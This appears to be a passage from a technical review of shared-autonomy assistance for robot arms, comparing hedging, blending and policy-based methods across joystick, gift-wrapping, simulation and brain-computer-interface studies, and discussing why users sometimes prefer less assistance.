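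Blending can also hedge between goals. *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance* (Aronson and Short, 2024) studied how people adapt to assistance, using an algorithm that averages the best actions for each goal, weighted by each goal's estimated probability, and scales the result to full speed. The algorithm then blends this with the user's command in fixed shares, as Newman and colleagues did with POMDP-based assistance. From the starting position in the two-object example, this robot would help move the hand straight forward when both objects are equally likely to be the goal, as the policy method does.

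Scaling to full speed causes a problem midway between the objects. At odds of 51/49, the two pulls almost cancel, leaving an average action of 0.02, so the policy method would barely move the hand. Aronson and Short's algorithm scales the same 0.02 up to a full-speed command towards the slightly more likely object. A version without the scaling would be better for comparison with the policy method.

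Hedging and adding are therefore separate design choices. The two methods in the joystick studies differed in both, so the difference in time can't be attributed to either alone. Researchers could measure what hedging contributes by comparing a method that hedges and averages, like Aronson and Short's, with single-goal blending at the same shares and top speed.

Learning the robot's share of control from data is another way to strengthen blending, but early results were modest. Oh and colleagues recorded people moving a simulated gripper with hand gestures. Once each person's goal was known, the researchers calculated the share that would have brought the motion closest to the ideal and trained a neural network to predict it. In a pilot with five people, completion was faster with the learned rule than it had been with direct control in an earlier test, but the learned rule did only about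 as well as a hand-written blending rule.

In that earlier test, which had eight participants and used the hand-written rule, people were slightly slower with assistance than with direct control when there were obstacles. The goal predictor had learned from motions in an empty space, so it often mistook a detour round an obstacle for a move towards a different goal, and people had to fight the controller. A more careful rule for setting the robot's share of control can limit the harm from these mistakes, but it can't supply the missing information about the goal.

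Hedging probably accounts for part of the time saved in both joystick studies. The evidence is stronger for the feeding study, where the robot could turn the fork usefully before it had identified the bite the user wanted. But the late start of blending and the addition of the two commands would both have favoured the policy method, and neither study measured by how much.

### The gift-wrapping study

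The speed advantage disappeared when researchers at Carnegie Mellon tried hedging in a task where the robot worked beside the person. In *Human-Robot Shared Workspace Collaboration via Hindsight Optimization*, Pellegrinelli, Admoni and colleagues (2016) had people wrap gifts with HERB, the two-armed robot from the study of timid and aggressive assistance. Four boxes stood in a row between the person and the robot. The person had to tie a ribbon round each box and the robot had to stamp each one with a marker, in any order. Tying a bow was hard while the robot's hand was in the way.

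In this task the robot has to predict the person's goal in order to avoid it. A depth camera followed the person's hand, and the robot inferred which box they were heading for by comparing their path with the most efficient path to each box. The study compared three ways of using that prediction, which the later paper by Javdani, Admoni and colleagues calls policy, plan and fixed:

- With the policy method, the robot worked out, for each box the person might want, the cost of reaching the cheapest other box. It weighted these costs by its belief and kept adjusting its motion as the belief changed.
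- With the plan method, the robot waited until its belief in one box reached 50%. It then chose a different box and stamped it, without checking again where the person was going.
- With the fixed method, the robot stamped the boxes in a random order and ignored the person.

The researchers recruited 28 people, 14 women and 14 men with an average age of 24, and excluded two who hadn't followed the directions. Each person did the task once with each method, in counterbalanced order, and answered eight questions about safety and collaboration after each run. The researchers counted a collision whenever the robot's hand came within 8 cm of the person's, even without contact. They left five more people out of the distance measurements because of tracking errors.

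| Measure | Policy | Plan | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of trial time in collision | 0% | 0.44% | – |
| Trials with a collision | 0 of 26 | 8 of 26 | 12 of 26 |
| Time until the robot finished | 64.6 s | 56.7 s | 46.4 s |
| Time until both had finished | 65.9 s | 60.6 s | 58.6 s |
| Time the person spent idle | 0.46 s | – | 1.62 s |
| Average rating without a collision, from 1 to 7 | 5.31 | 5.39 | 5.63 |
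| Average rating with a collision | – | 4.88 | 4.45 |

A dash means that the researchers gave no figure or that there were no such trials.

The policy method was clearly better at avoiding collisions. Collision time differed significantly between policy and plan (p = 0.033), though the difference, 0.44% of a trial, is only about a quarter of a second. The number of people affected is stronger evidence. Eight of the 26 had a collision when using plan and none did when using policy. If the methods were equally safe, a split that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. The smallest distance between the two hands during a trial did not differ significantly between methods (p = 0.257).

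The plan method was a weak baseline in this respect because the robot stopped tracking the person once it had chosen a box. When the robot's belief in one box is exactly 50%, there is an even chance that the person is heading for one of the other three. If those three are equally likely, the robot has a one in six chance of choosing the same box as the person, and it won't detect the conflict until it has finished stamping. A robot that predicted a single goal but kept checking the prediction might have avoided many of these collisions. The comparison therefore tested hedging and continual adjustment together. The methods also used different motion planners, which could have affected both collisions and speed.

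With the policy method, the robot took 7.9 seconds longer to finish than with plan, and the whole job took 5.3 seconds longer, or about 9%. Pellegrinelli and colleagues attribute the robot's delay to constantly watching the person and adjusting its motion. The person's completion time did not differ significantly between the three methods (p = 0.115).

From the same data, the original report found no significant difference in total time between policy and plan after a Bonferroni correction, while the later paper gives p = 0.032 after the less strict Holm-Bonferroni procedure. The original report also describes the fixed method as significantly faster overall than plan. This is hard to accept because the difference was only 2.0 seconds, with standard deviations of 14.1 and 7.1 seconds.

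These results don't fit well with the abstract of the later paper, which lists reaching goals faster, less user input, less idle time and fewer collisions as advantages of its method over predict-then-act methods. The list combines findings from different experiments. The joystick studies support the claims about speed and input, and the gift-wrapping study supports the claim about collisions. The policy method was slower than plan in gift-wrapping, so the speed claim holds only for the teleoperation tasks.

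The evidence on idle time is also limited. People spent significantly less time waiting with the policy method than with the fixed one, but the original report gives no significant difference between policy and plan. The policy method saved only 1.16 seconds of waiting over the fixed method, while the whole job took 7.3 seconds longer.

People gave lower ratings after a collision (p = 0.018), but once the researchers controlled for collisions, ratings did not differ significantly by method (p = 0.733). Pellegrinelli and colleagues argue that the results still favour the policy method because it prevented the collisions that people disliked. If so, the benefit to satisfaction was slight. Across all trials, the average rating was 5.31 for policy, 5.23 for plan and 5.08 for fixed. Plan averaged only 0.08 points below policy even though eight people had a collision while using it.

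### Simulated tests with an obstacle

Researchers have continued to apply POMDPs to assisted grasping. *Shared Autonomy of a Robotic Manipulator for Grasping Under Human Intent Uncertainty* (Yow, Garg and Ang, 2024) does so for a robot that is unsure what the user intends. Fontaine and Nikolaidis had earlier compared POMDP-based assistance directly with blending, in simulations without human participants where a simulated user steered an arm towards an object with an obstacle in the way.

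The simulated user followed the shortest safe path, except that the program could shift five points along it sideways by up to 5 cm each. A search algorithm called MAP-Elites looked for the layouts and user errors that made the task take longest, up to a limit of 15 seconds. It sorted the scenarios into a grid by the sideways distance between the object and the obstacle, how much the user strayed from the best path, and whether the arm hit the obstacle. It kept only the slowest scenario in each cell, then altered those to look for slower ones. It generated 20,000 scenarios.

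The search filled 47% of the cells for hindsight optimization and 69% for blending. These figures measure the variety of situations the search could produce, including harmless ones, rather than failure rates. Half the cells were for trials without a collision, so at least 19 of blending's 69 percentage points must have come from collisions. That is at least 38% of the collision cells. For hindsight optimization, those cells were almost empty, and the researchers attributed the few exceptions to delays in the simulator.

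Some of the blending collisions happened even when the simulated user steered almost perfectly, because the user and the robot chose opposite sides of the obstacle, as Trautman had predicted. Others happened when the user steered very erratically. With hindsight optimization, when the object was directly behind the obstacle, the arm sometimes swung back and forth between moving in to grasp and backing away until time ran out.

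In trials without a collision, the average time was 6.70 seconds with hindsight optimization and 7.95 seconds with blending. These averages cover the slowest scenarios the search could find, so they don't describe typical performance. Blending lost time when the user's and robot's commands opposed each other or when the user's command was weak. If the robot commands 10 cm per second and the user only 2 cm per second in the same direction, a blend that gives the robot 60% of the control moves the arm at 6.8 cm per second.

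None of this difference came from hedging, because there was only one possible goal and so no uncertainty for the robot to hedge against. Fontaine and Nikolaidis point out that with one goal, hindsight optimization is identical to aggressive blending. They therefore compared hindsight optimization with timid blending, which gave the robot a fixed 60% share of control. In effect, the experiment compared full robot control with partial robot control, and full control was faster and safer.

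The safety result doesn't carry over to the joystick studies either. In the obstacle simulations, the user's commands served only as evidence of the goal and did not move the arm directly, so a careless command couldn't push it into the obstacle. Fontaine and Nikolaidis also changed the cost function so that the robot planned a path around the obstacle. Neither was true of the version people used in the joystick studies.

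Other simulations by the same researchers included uncertainty about the goal but tested only hindsight optimization. When one bottle stood closely behind another and the user wanted the farther one, the robot could get stuck at the nearer bottle, even if the user steered almost perfectly. This happened because the cost function falls near a target. As the hand passed close to the first bottle, the robot assigned a high probability to that bottle being the goal, and its movement towards the bottle cancelled the user's command.

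In these simulations, the user's commands grew weaker as the hand approached each point on the path. A person could have escaped by pushing the joystick as hard as possible, but would have had to push against the robot's assistance. Fontaine and Nikolaidis reproduced some of the failures on a real arm with a joystick, but they did not run a user study.

Blending could well have the same problem if it used the same predictor, particularly with the distance rule. Removing the fall in cost near a target solved the problem in the cases the researchers checked. They also suggest the milder change of setting the distance at which the cost begins to fall according to how far apart the objects are.

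## Control by brain-computer interface

A brain-computer interface (BCI) converts recorded brain activity into commands, so people who can't move a joystick can still steer a robot arm. Some interfaces use electrodes implanted in the brain, while others use electroencephalography (EEG), which picks up weaker signals through the scalp. In both cases, a program called a decoder estimates what the user is trying to do from a limited recording. Its commands are noisier than a joystick's and often cover fewer degrees of freedom. *Task Level Hierarchical System for BCI-enabled Shared Autonomy* (Akinola, Chen and colleagues) cites surveys in which users found such systems fatiguing and frustrating. BCI users therefore stand to gain more from assistance than joystick users do, but the robot has worse evidence of what they want.

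### How noise slows the prediction of the goal

In the earlier example with a cup and a block, three pushes to the left raised the robot's belief in the cup from 0.50 to 0.95. Suppose a decoder replaces half of the user's commands with left, forward or right at random, and the robot's model accounts for this. The probability of a decoded left command is then 0.378 if the user wants the cup and 0.244 if they want the block, so one left command raises the belief from 0.50 to only 0.61. To reach 0.95, the robot needs seven more left commands than right ones. If the user always intends left, the decoder outputs left two thirds of the time and right one sixth of the time, so the robot needs about 14 commands instead of 3.

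If the robot's model doesn't allow for the noise, the belief rises faster but is less reliable. For example, if four in five commands are random and the robot treats them all as deliberate, it will become 95% sure of the wrong object about 16% of the time.

### A blending system for people with brain implants

In *Autonomy Infused Teleoperation with Application to BCI Manipulation*, Muelling, Venkatraman and colleagues (2015) tested assistance with two people who had tetraplegia (paralysis of all four limbs). Their system uses predict-then-blend, although two of the researchers, Javdani and Bagnell, published their first paper on hindsight optimization the same year. In *Blending of brain-machine interface and vision-guided autonomous robotics improves neuroprosthetic arm performance*, Downey, Weiss and colleagues (2016) give fuller results for the same two users. Their data include sessions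 already reported in the 2015 paper, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

One user was a 54-year-old woman with a degenerative disease. She had received two 96-channel electrode arrays in her motor cortex, the area that controls movement, 31 months before the tests. She had once controlled ten degrees of freedom, but the signals had deteriorated and she could control only four. The other user was a 28-year-old man with a spinal cord injury, who had received his implants two to three months before the tests. His four arrays were in areas that process touch and spatial information rather than in the motor cortex, which probably made his control worse.

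Both users steered an arm with seven degrees of freedom and a three-fingered hand. They controlled the hand's position in three dimensions and its opening and closing, while the computer kept the wrist in a neutral position. The assistance worked in four steps:

- A depth camera located the objects on the table by matching them to a library of 3D models. The library also listed good grasps for each object.
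- The robot predicted which object the user wanted from the path of the hand.
- It chose a grasp for that object. Each grasp had a "capture envelope", a cone 25 cm long that widened outwards from the object along a safe direction of approach.
- Once the hand was inside the envelope, the robot blended its own motion towards the grasp with the user's command.

The predictor uses the detour-cost formula from Dragan and Srinivasa's work, with distance as the cost. The path so far adds the same amount to every object's cost and cancels out, so the robot picks the object whose distance from the hand has decreased most since the start. This suits a noisy interface because the prediction depends only on the hand's position, so wobbles that leave the hand in the same place don't affect it. The decoder produced a new command every 20 or 30 milliseconds but smoothed the neural signals over about 450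 milliseconds, so one error could affect 15 or more commands in a row. A predictor that treated each command as new evidence would count the same error many times.

The drawback is that the hand's position also reflects the robot's assistance, and the predictor in the joystick studies didn't count that assistance as evidence of the goal.

As in the joystick studies, the robot's share of control depended on distance. With $\alpha$ as the robot's share, the rule that Downey and colleagues used is

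$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1+e^{11.6D-6.9}}$$

where $D$ is the remaining distance to the grasp, scaled to be 1 at the far end of the envelope and 0 at the grasp itself. The robot has 1% of the control when the hand enters at the far end, 75% when it is halfway in, and 98% when it is three quarters of the way in. A user could hardly pull away from the wrong object against a share that large. Muelling and colleagues therefore gave control back to the user when the user's command differed greatly from the robot's plan. Downey and colleagues report that the man did manage to move away from a block that the system had wrongly identified as his target.

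### Results with and without assistance

The main test was part of the Action Research Arm Test, which clinicians use to assess arm function after a stroke. Users had two minutes to pick up a block, between 2.5 and 10 cm wide, and place it on a raised platform. In a test based on the clinical Box and Blocks test, the woman carried a block from one side of the table to the other as many times as she could in two minutes. In a third test, the man had to lift one of two blocks 10 cm apart. The Box and Blocks figures below come from Muelling and colleagues, and the others come from Downey and colleagues. Users rated difficulty from 1 (easiest) to 10.

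| Test | Measure | With assistance | Without assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action Research Arm Test, woman | Successful trials | 28 of 36 | 8 of 36 |
| | Median time | 17.5 s | 31.5 s |
| | Difficulty | 4.1 | 7.7 |
| Action Research Arm Test, man | Successful trials | 11 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| | Difficulty | 4.4 | 8.1 |
| Choice of two blocks, man | Successful trials | 22 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| | Median time | 8.3 s | 26.3 s |
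| | Difficulty | 1.4 | 5.6 |
| Box and Blocks, woman | Transfers in two minutes | 5.2 | 2.6 |
| | Difficulty | 3.0 | 6.6 |

Assistance raised the success rate for both users in the arm test (p < 0.001 for each). The woman's reduction in time was not significant (p = 0.31), because she had only eight unassisted successes to compare. With assistance, her hand travelled a median of 0.70 m before the first attempt to grasp, compared with 2.04 m without it, but the path after the final grasp was about the same length.

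The Box and Blocks average combines two dissimilar sessions. In the first, the woman moved the block 15 times with assistance and 12 times without, over three runs each. The researchers called this result inconclusive because the arm often blocked the camera's view. In the second, she moved the block 11 times with assistance and once without, over two runs each. By then, they had told her to wait until the camera could see the block and had changed the assisted mode to ignore brief signals to let go.

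The woman also used the system to open a door. The robot turned the handle automatically and kept the hand on the arc of the door's swing. She opened the door four times in one session, and in two other attempts she turned the handle but couldn't produce the backward command to pull. An experienced operator also used the system to pour from a can, glass or canteen. All ten attempts succeeded, but the operator used a game controller, so the result isn't evidence about BCIs.

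### What the researchers compared

Every comparison was between assistance and nearly unassisted control. Without assistance, the robot still limited the arm's workspace and softened its contact with objects, but it didn't help users reach or grasp. These results show that blending can help BCI users a great deal, but not whether POMDP-based assistance would help them more or less than blending does. No published study appears to have compared the two methods with users controlling a robot through a neural interface.

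Besides blending, the robot kept the hand open until it was in position and stopped it from dropping objects when the decoder produced a brief release signal. This help with the grip may explain much of the benefit of assistance. In the session that Muelling and colleagues report, the woman grasped the object without assistance in 13 of 15 trials but completed none, because she couldn't carry it to the platform without dropping it. Help with the grip alone might have let her complete many of those trials.

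The arm test also had only one object on the table, so there was no uncertainty about the goal to hedge against. The test with two blocks is more relevant, and the predictor did well in it. Only one of the man's 24 assisted trials ended with the wrong block. He completed 32 of another 36 assisted trials with two blocks, and Muelling and colleagues attribute only one failure to a wrong prediction.

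The researchers didn't tell users when the assistance was on. Users could recognise it anyway, but they never said that it interfered with what they intended. Joystick users in the grasping study were less tolerant of assistance, perhaps because they could already do the task well without it. In the journal version of their paper, Muelling, Venkatraman and colleagues (2017) also report on two users and again find that assistance made tasks easier.

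### Scalp electrodes and AI copilots

Blending has also worked with EEG, in a larger study. Kokorin, Zehra and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-Autonomous Continuous Robotic Arm Control Using an Augmented Reality Brain-Computer Interface*, had 18 healthy people steer a robot arm by looking at flickering lights. Each light flickered at its own frequency, and activity in the brain's visual areas follows the frequency of the light a person attends to. An augmented-reality headset displayed five lights around the robot's hand, and attending to one moved the hand toward it.

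Participants had 38.5 seconds to touch one of four objects on a shelf without hitting anything else. Each did 24 trials with direct control and 24 with assistance. *Shared Robotic Arm Control Using an Augmented Reality Brain-Computer Interface*, a short account of the same study, describes how the robot blended the user's command with motion towards the predicted object, according to its confidence in the prediction. The team had previously tested predictive shared control with simulated BCI commands.

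Assistance raised the average success rate from 40.5% to 76.6%, a gain of 36.1 percentage points (95% interval 25.3 to 46.9). It also shortened the hand's path by 26.8% and lowered workload by 11.6 points on a standard questionnaire (p = 0.02). The study is stronger evidence than the tests with two implant users that blending works with a poor interface, because it had more participants and their results were consistent. But it too compared blending only with direct control.

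UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes a UCLA study of an "AI copilot" that uses a camera to observe the scene and infers the user's intent from the decoded movements. Four people wearing EEG caps, one of whom was paralysed from the waist down, moved a cursor to eight targets and used a robot arm to move four blocks to set positions. All four were significantly faster with the copilot. The paralysed participant took about six and a half minutes to move the blocks with it and couldn't complete the task without it.

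The review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* adds that, with the copilot, the healthy participants reached cursor targets at 2.1 times their unassisted rate and the paralysed participant at 3.9 times. The paralysed participant also had a 93% success rate in the arm task with the copilot. In Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis*, the bioengineer Eduardo Fernández cautions that the study had only one patient and that its tasks weren't designed to resemble daily life. This participant was also paralysed from the waist down, which normally leaves the arms usable, and so wasn't typical of the people who would need such an arm.

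Some neural commands are better than these. *A high-performance brain–computer interface for finger decoding and quadcopter game control* describes an implant that let a person with tetraplegia control four degrees of freedom of finger movement and reach 76 targets a minute. Whether strong assistance is justified therefore depends on the interface, and for implants this may change as the signals deteriorate.

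### Whether noise favours hedging or caution

A robot takes longer to identify the user's goal when commands are noisy. If it waits until then to help, the user must steer alone for longer, with commands that take effort to produce. A robot that hedges between goals can start helping sooner. In the test with two blocks, the blocks' centres were 17.5 cm apart, and the hand started roughly half a metre away from them if its starting position was the same as in the arm test. With the blocks side by side at that distance, a hedging robot could have moved towards both at about 98% of its full assisting speed, even when each was equally likely to be the goal. The blending robot gave no help until the hand entered an envelope that began about 25 cm from a block.

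But Downey and colleagues conclude that assistance helped mostly by steadying the hand near the object. Without it, the man often hovered close to a block but couldn't hold the hand still enough to grasp it, so the early part of the reach doesn't seem to have been the main problem. Near the objects, the possible goals require different movements, so hedging helps less. The feeding study was different because the hardest part, turning the fork, was the same for every bite.

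Noise also makes it harder for users to correct the robot. Suppose the robot pulls left at full speed towards the wrong object, the user tries to push right at full speed, and half of the decoded commands are random. The random commands cancel out on average, so the user's push is half as strong. Under blending, the user can then overcome the robot only if the robot's share of control is below a third, compared with a half without noise. Under the policy method, with the two objects on opposite sides and both far away, the user can overcome the robot only while the robot's belief in the wrong object is below 0.75. With a joystick and the same top speeds, the user could overcome it at any belief short of certainty.

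The policy method also depends more on accurate probabilities, because each object's probability determines how strongly the method pulls towards it. Muelling and colleagues' robot only has to rank the right object first, since distance determines how much it helps. If the model underestimates the noise, the policy method will pull too hard towards one object too early, but the blending robot will behave the same unless the ranking changes.

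The policy method never acts just to learn the goal, so it needs a steady supply of informative commands, which people who tire quickly may not be able to provide. Akinola and colleagues' robot instead works on its own until it faces a choice, such as which object to pick up, then displays the options as flickering lights. In simulated tests with two people, the system identified the chosen option every time when there were two or three options, but only 75% of the time when there were four. Each question took 5 to 12 seconds of recording, which is slow for a joystick user but may be worthwhile for someone who would otherwise have to steer the whole way.

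A noisier decoder is therefore more reason to help early when every plausible goal requires the same movement, and more reason to be cautious when the goals require different ones. An experiment could test this by comparing both methods at several levels of decoder noise, with the objects sometimes close together and sometimes far apart.

### Reading the goal before the movement

A decoder can also infer the goal instead of the movement. In *NI-ACT*, Li, Lee and colleagues (2026) used neural recordings from monkeys that were reaching for targets, some behind barriers. A neural network decoded the intended direction once from a brief recording, and a simulated robot arm then used its cameras to grasp the cube in that direction. The best version lifted the correct cube in 108 of 132 scenes.

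The network was less accurate with early recordings. Using activity from the premotor cortex, which helps plan movements, it identified the correct direction out of seven 59.2% of the time just before the signal to move, and 97.2% of the time with a longer recording centred on the start of the movement. If the method worked for people, a robot that acted on the early recording would still benefit from considering several goals, though it would have little need to do so if it could reliably identify the goal before the hand moved.

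The robot would also need a way for the user to correct it. In a test with no user in the loop, Li and colleagues deliberately gave the robot recordings for the wrong direction. In the 16 cases where another cube lay in that direction, it followed the wrong signal 13 times and never grasped the original target. Decoders also lose accuracy from one day to the next. When the researchers trained one on three sessions and tested it on a fourth, its accuracy was 71% to 87%, compared with 91% to 99% within a session. A robot that kept using the first day's noise estimate would be overconfident the next day.

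## Why faster assistance was not always preferred

In both joystick studies, the policy method was faster than blending but made users feel less in control. The feeding users significantly preferred it, while the grasping users leaned towards blending. Feeling less in control can't explain this difference by itself, because both groups reported it.

A user who accepts assistance saves time and effort but gives up some control, and the arm becomes harder to predict. The feeding users may have benefited more than the grasping users, or minded the drawbacks less. Chance may also explain part of the difference between the studies.

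### Could it be chance?

Finding a significant preference in one study but not in another doesn't show that the two groups of users differed. The grasping study had only ten people, so it could easily have missed a preference in either direction. But the two groups leaned in opposite directions, and a rough calculation shows how surprising that is.

The calculation expresses each group's preference in standard deviations. The grasping users' average answer was 1.10 points on the blending side of neutral, or 0.63 standard deviations. Javdani and colleagues don't give average rankings for the feeding study, but the corrected p-value for policy over blending was 0.006, so the uncorrected value was probably about 0.001. With 21 users' rankings left after the published exclusions, that value corresponds to a preference of about 0.7 standard deviations for the policy method. The gap between the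 groups is therefore about 1.3 standard deviations, with a standard error of about 0.4.

A gap of more than three standard errors is unlikely to be chance. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the grasping users rated their preference between two methods and the feeding users ranked four. Both studies asked whether people would like to use each method, and the gap there is about one standard deviation, or between two and three standard errors. Chance could explain why the grasping users leaned towards blending instead of being neutral, but it probably doesn't explain the whole difference between the studies.

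Even if the difference is real, it could be due to the task, the users or the equipment. The grasping users all had robotics experience and steered with two joysticks, whereas the feeding users came from the local community and used one joystick with three modes. The two groups also used different robot arms.

### Control for its own sake

If people value control for its own sake, they should resist giving it up even when assistance saves them work. The evidence researchers cite most often for this is *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction* (Kim, Knudsen and colleagues, 2012). Ten people with spinal cord injuries used a robot arm for one to two hours a week over three weeks, fetching six objects from two shelves. Some controlled the arm manually, with a separate command for each movement and rotation of the gripper. Others clicked on an object in a camera image, and the robot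 fetched it.

By the end, the two groups took about the same time. The autonomous mode required much less effort but did not make users correspondingly more satisfied. Kim, Hazlett and colleagues' earlier report on the same study, *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction*, gives the scores. The questionnaire asked how the device affected users' sense of competence, adaptability and self-esteem, on a scale from −3 to 3.

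| Score | Autonomous mode | Manual mode |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | 1.97 (SD 0.60) | 2.18 (SD 0.45) |
| Adaptability | 2.13 (SD 0.81) | 2.70 (SD 0.22) |
| Self-esteem | 1.90 (SD 0.77) | 1.70 (SD 0.29) |
| Average of the three | 2.00 (SD 0.67) | 2.19 (SD 0.22) |

This result is too weak to establish a preference for manual control, although later papers often describe it that way. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one mode and didn't ask them to choose between the two. The 0.19 difference in average scores is also small. If each group had five people, its standard error would be about 0.32, so chance could easily produce a difference of that size. In interviews, users said that they could benefit from the robot's autonomy and that they were satisfied with being in charge in the manual mode. The study is good evidence that reducing effort doesn't automatically increase satisfaction,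 but it provides little evidence of how much extra effort people would accept to keep control.

A more direct way to find out is to let people set the level of assistance themselves. *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics* (Gopinath, Jain and Argall, 2016) did this with a robot arm controlled by blending. The 17 participants, four of whom had spinal cord injuries, steered the Kinova arm with a joystick. In one task they reached for a mug or a box, and in the other they moved a spoon into one of two bowls.

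Users first tried direct teleoperation and three preset levels of assistance. They then asked for changes, using words such as "more" or "little less", and an operator adjusted the blending rule by changing how confident the robot had to be before it helped, how quickly its share of control grew, and how large that share could become. Users repeated this until they were satisfied, which took about 10 minutes on average.

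Each user chose a setting once for each task, 34 rounds in total. In seven rounds, the user's chosen setting was slower than the maximum preset by at least one standard error, and in 14 it needed more mode switches. Gopinath and colleagues conclude that users weren't simply minimising time or effort, since they had already tried a setting that did better on those measures.

The figure for time, seven rounds out of 34, is weaker evidence than it seems. Even if the chosen setting were as fast as the maximum, random variation would make it look slower by at least one standard error in about 16% of rounds, or five or six out of 34. The better evidence is that uninjured users reduced the assistance when they adjusted it for their second task (p = 0.006), and their performance got worse. They may have wanted more control, or felt that they had become good enough at steering to need less help.

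Collier and colleagues gave people a dial that set the robot's share of control at any point during a grasp. Besides the loss of agency described earlier, they found that people rated their agency higher in trials where the hand took a longer path (r = 0.52). If people cared mainly about agency, they should have turned the dial down, especially since they had been told that time didn't matter.

Participants usually avoided giving the robot all or none of the control. In 53.6% of the 192 recorded trials, the robot's average share was at or near 0.5, where the dial started. Participants let the robot choose the direction of movement (a share of around 1) in 20.3% of trials, about four times as often as they refused all help (a share of 0, in 4.7%).

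This is suggestive, but each person did eight trials, so about five people could account for all the trials near full assistance. Participants also kept control of the arm's speed even with the dial at 1, and could stop the arm by letting go of the joystick. The many trials near 0.5 are hard to interpret because people may have liked that level or just not moved the dial.

### When people give up control willingly

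Other studies found that people were happy with methods that reduced their control. In *Assisted Teleoperation Strategies for Aggressively Controlling a Robot Arm with 2D Input*, You and Hauser (2011) had 22 novices move a simulated arm through cluttered scenes by clicking and dragging with a mouse. They split the novices into five groups, each with a different control strategy. Three strategies helped the arm avoid obstacles, and people who used these felt noticeably less in control than those who used the two basic ones.

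One of the three was a motion planner that worked out a safe path in real time. People completed tasks twice as fast with it as with any other strategy and rated it highly for overall satisfaction. *Cooperative motion planning for human-operated robots*, a page from Hauser's laboratory, reports that the planner's collision rate was a twelfth of that with basic control of the hand's position. As in the study by Kim and colleagues, each person used only one method. Each group here had only four or five people.

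*Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams* (Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2014) examined a different kind of control, the authority to decide who does which job. People worked in teams with a robot to assemble a Lego model. The researchers expected workers to be most satisfied when they had part of the authority, but the workers preferred to leave the decisions to the robot (p < 0.001). The researchers concluded that people would rather belong to an efficient team than have a say in scheduling if their involvement slows the team down.

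That result may not carry over to steering an arm. Someone might let a robot decide who fetches the next brick but still object if it moved a hand they were trying to control. Giving up authority can also make people less aware of the situation. Javdani and colleagues cite later work by Gombolay's group in which this happened when an autonomous system assigned the goals.

A study of brain-controlled assistive robots had similar results to these two. According to PsyPost's *Brain controlled assistive robots work best when they share the workload*, participants rated full automation highest for usability and lowest for workload, but felt less in control with it. Shared autonomy had a higher success rate, at 80% compared with 66.7%.

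People evidently value control, but they often give it up to get something else. A wish for control could explain why some users in the grasping task disliked the policy method, but it can't explain why those in the feeding task accepted a similar loss of control, unless they valued control less or gained more by giving it up.

### Whether difficulty changes the value of control

Dragan and Srinivasa proposed that people give up control when a task is hard and the robot's help is correct. The two joystick studies seem at first to fit this explanation, since grasping was easy and feeding was hard.

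Dragan and Srinivasa also used difficulty to reconcile the results of Kim and colleagues with those of You and Hauser. But those results may not have conflicted much, because both studies compared ratings from separate small groups and didn't ask participants to choose between more and less assistance.

Kim and colleagues placed easy objects on a shelf at countertop height and hard ones on a low shelf near the floor. *Clinical Activities*, from the Assistive Robotics Lab at UCF, reports that the autonomous mode was significantly faster for the hard objects but not for the easy ones, although it needed fewer clicks for both. If difficulty determines how much people value autonomy, the autonomous group should have valued it more for the low shelf. The researchers measured satisfaction only once, at the end of the study, so the data can't show whether this happened.

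Assistance seems to reduce users' sense of agency however hard the task is. Jobert, Korghlou and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with swarm interfaces, in which users interact with a group of moving modules. More assistance reduced users' sense of agency, and task difficulty did not change this effect. If the same is true of robot arms, people who accept strong help with a hard task still feel the loss but mind it less. The answers from users in the feeding study fit this, since they felt less in control with the policy method but still liked it more than blending.

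Task difficulty also depends on the person. In the study by Gopinath and colleagues, the four users with spinal cord injuries increased the assistance for their second task (p = 0.020), while the uninjured users reduced it. Injured users were still significantly slower than uninjured ones with the maximum preset, but the difference was not significant with settings that users chose themselves (p = 0.096). Four people are too few to show that the groups had become equally fast, and the gap may have narrowed partly because uninjured users gave up some speed.

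In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues (2020) had a robot arm feed pieces of fruit to ten people with limited mobility, aged 28 to 57, who need help to eat. In the least autonomous version, users chose how the robot should spear the fruit, at what angle it should bring the fork to their mouth, and when it should approach. Three other versions each automated one of these decisions. Eight more people with mobility impairments watched videos of the robot feeding an actor.

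Collier and colleagues found no significant difference between the levels of autonomy, either in person or online. They say participants tended to prefer versions that took more effort but left them more control. This was only a trend, and it appeared mainly in comparisons with trials in which the robot made a deliberate mistake.

The six people with the greatest mobility limitations gave higher ratings on questions about autonomy than the other four (p < 0.03). This fits the idea that people want more help when it is harder to do without. But they also rated the robot as more useful in general, so they may have been more enthusiastic about the whole system. One of the six wanted to give a single command and have the robot decide everything else except its speed.

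Even the version with the least autonomy moved the arm by itself, so having more control meant choosing between options, not steering. One participant, who had access to a Kinova arm without autonomous features, estimated that using it to pick up one piece of fruit and bring it to his mouth would take about 45 minutes. Trials in the study averaged 1.5 minutes. Steering is hardly a practical alternative for someone in his position, however much he values control.

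Difficulty therefore probably affects how much control people will give up, but it doesn't fully explain the feeding study. Users did the same hard task with all four methods, yet on average they ranked blending below direct teleoperation, which gave them less help. The difference in ranking was not significant.

### Small savings and unexpected motion

Perhaps the policy method saved the grasping users too little time to outweigh its drawbacks. It saved roughly 6 or 7 seconds for the two users whose grasps Javdani plotted. In the feeding study, it saved roughly 25 seconds over blending, if alignment with blending took about 43 seconds as estimated earlier.

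A user who found the robot's behaviour annoying enough to spend an extra 10 seconds avoiding it would choose blending for grasping and the policy method for feeding. The same is true for any amount of extra time between about 7 and 25 seconds, so this explanation doesn't require people to value control differently in the two studies.

This explanation requires users to care about the seconds saved, not the proportion, because the policy method took roughly half as long as blending in both cases. The other studies are consistent with it. The planner by You and Hauser halved completion times, and users were satisfied. In the study by Kim and colleagues, the two modes ended up about equally fast, and users were no happier with autonomy.

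In the feeding study, users had a low opinion of full autonomy even though it was the fastest method. This is only weak evidence against explaining their preferences by time, because full autonomy also took away their choice of food.

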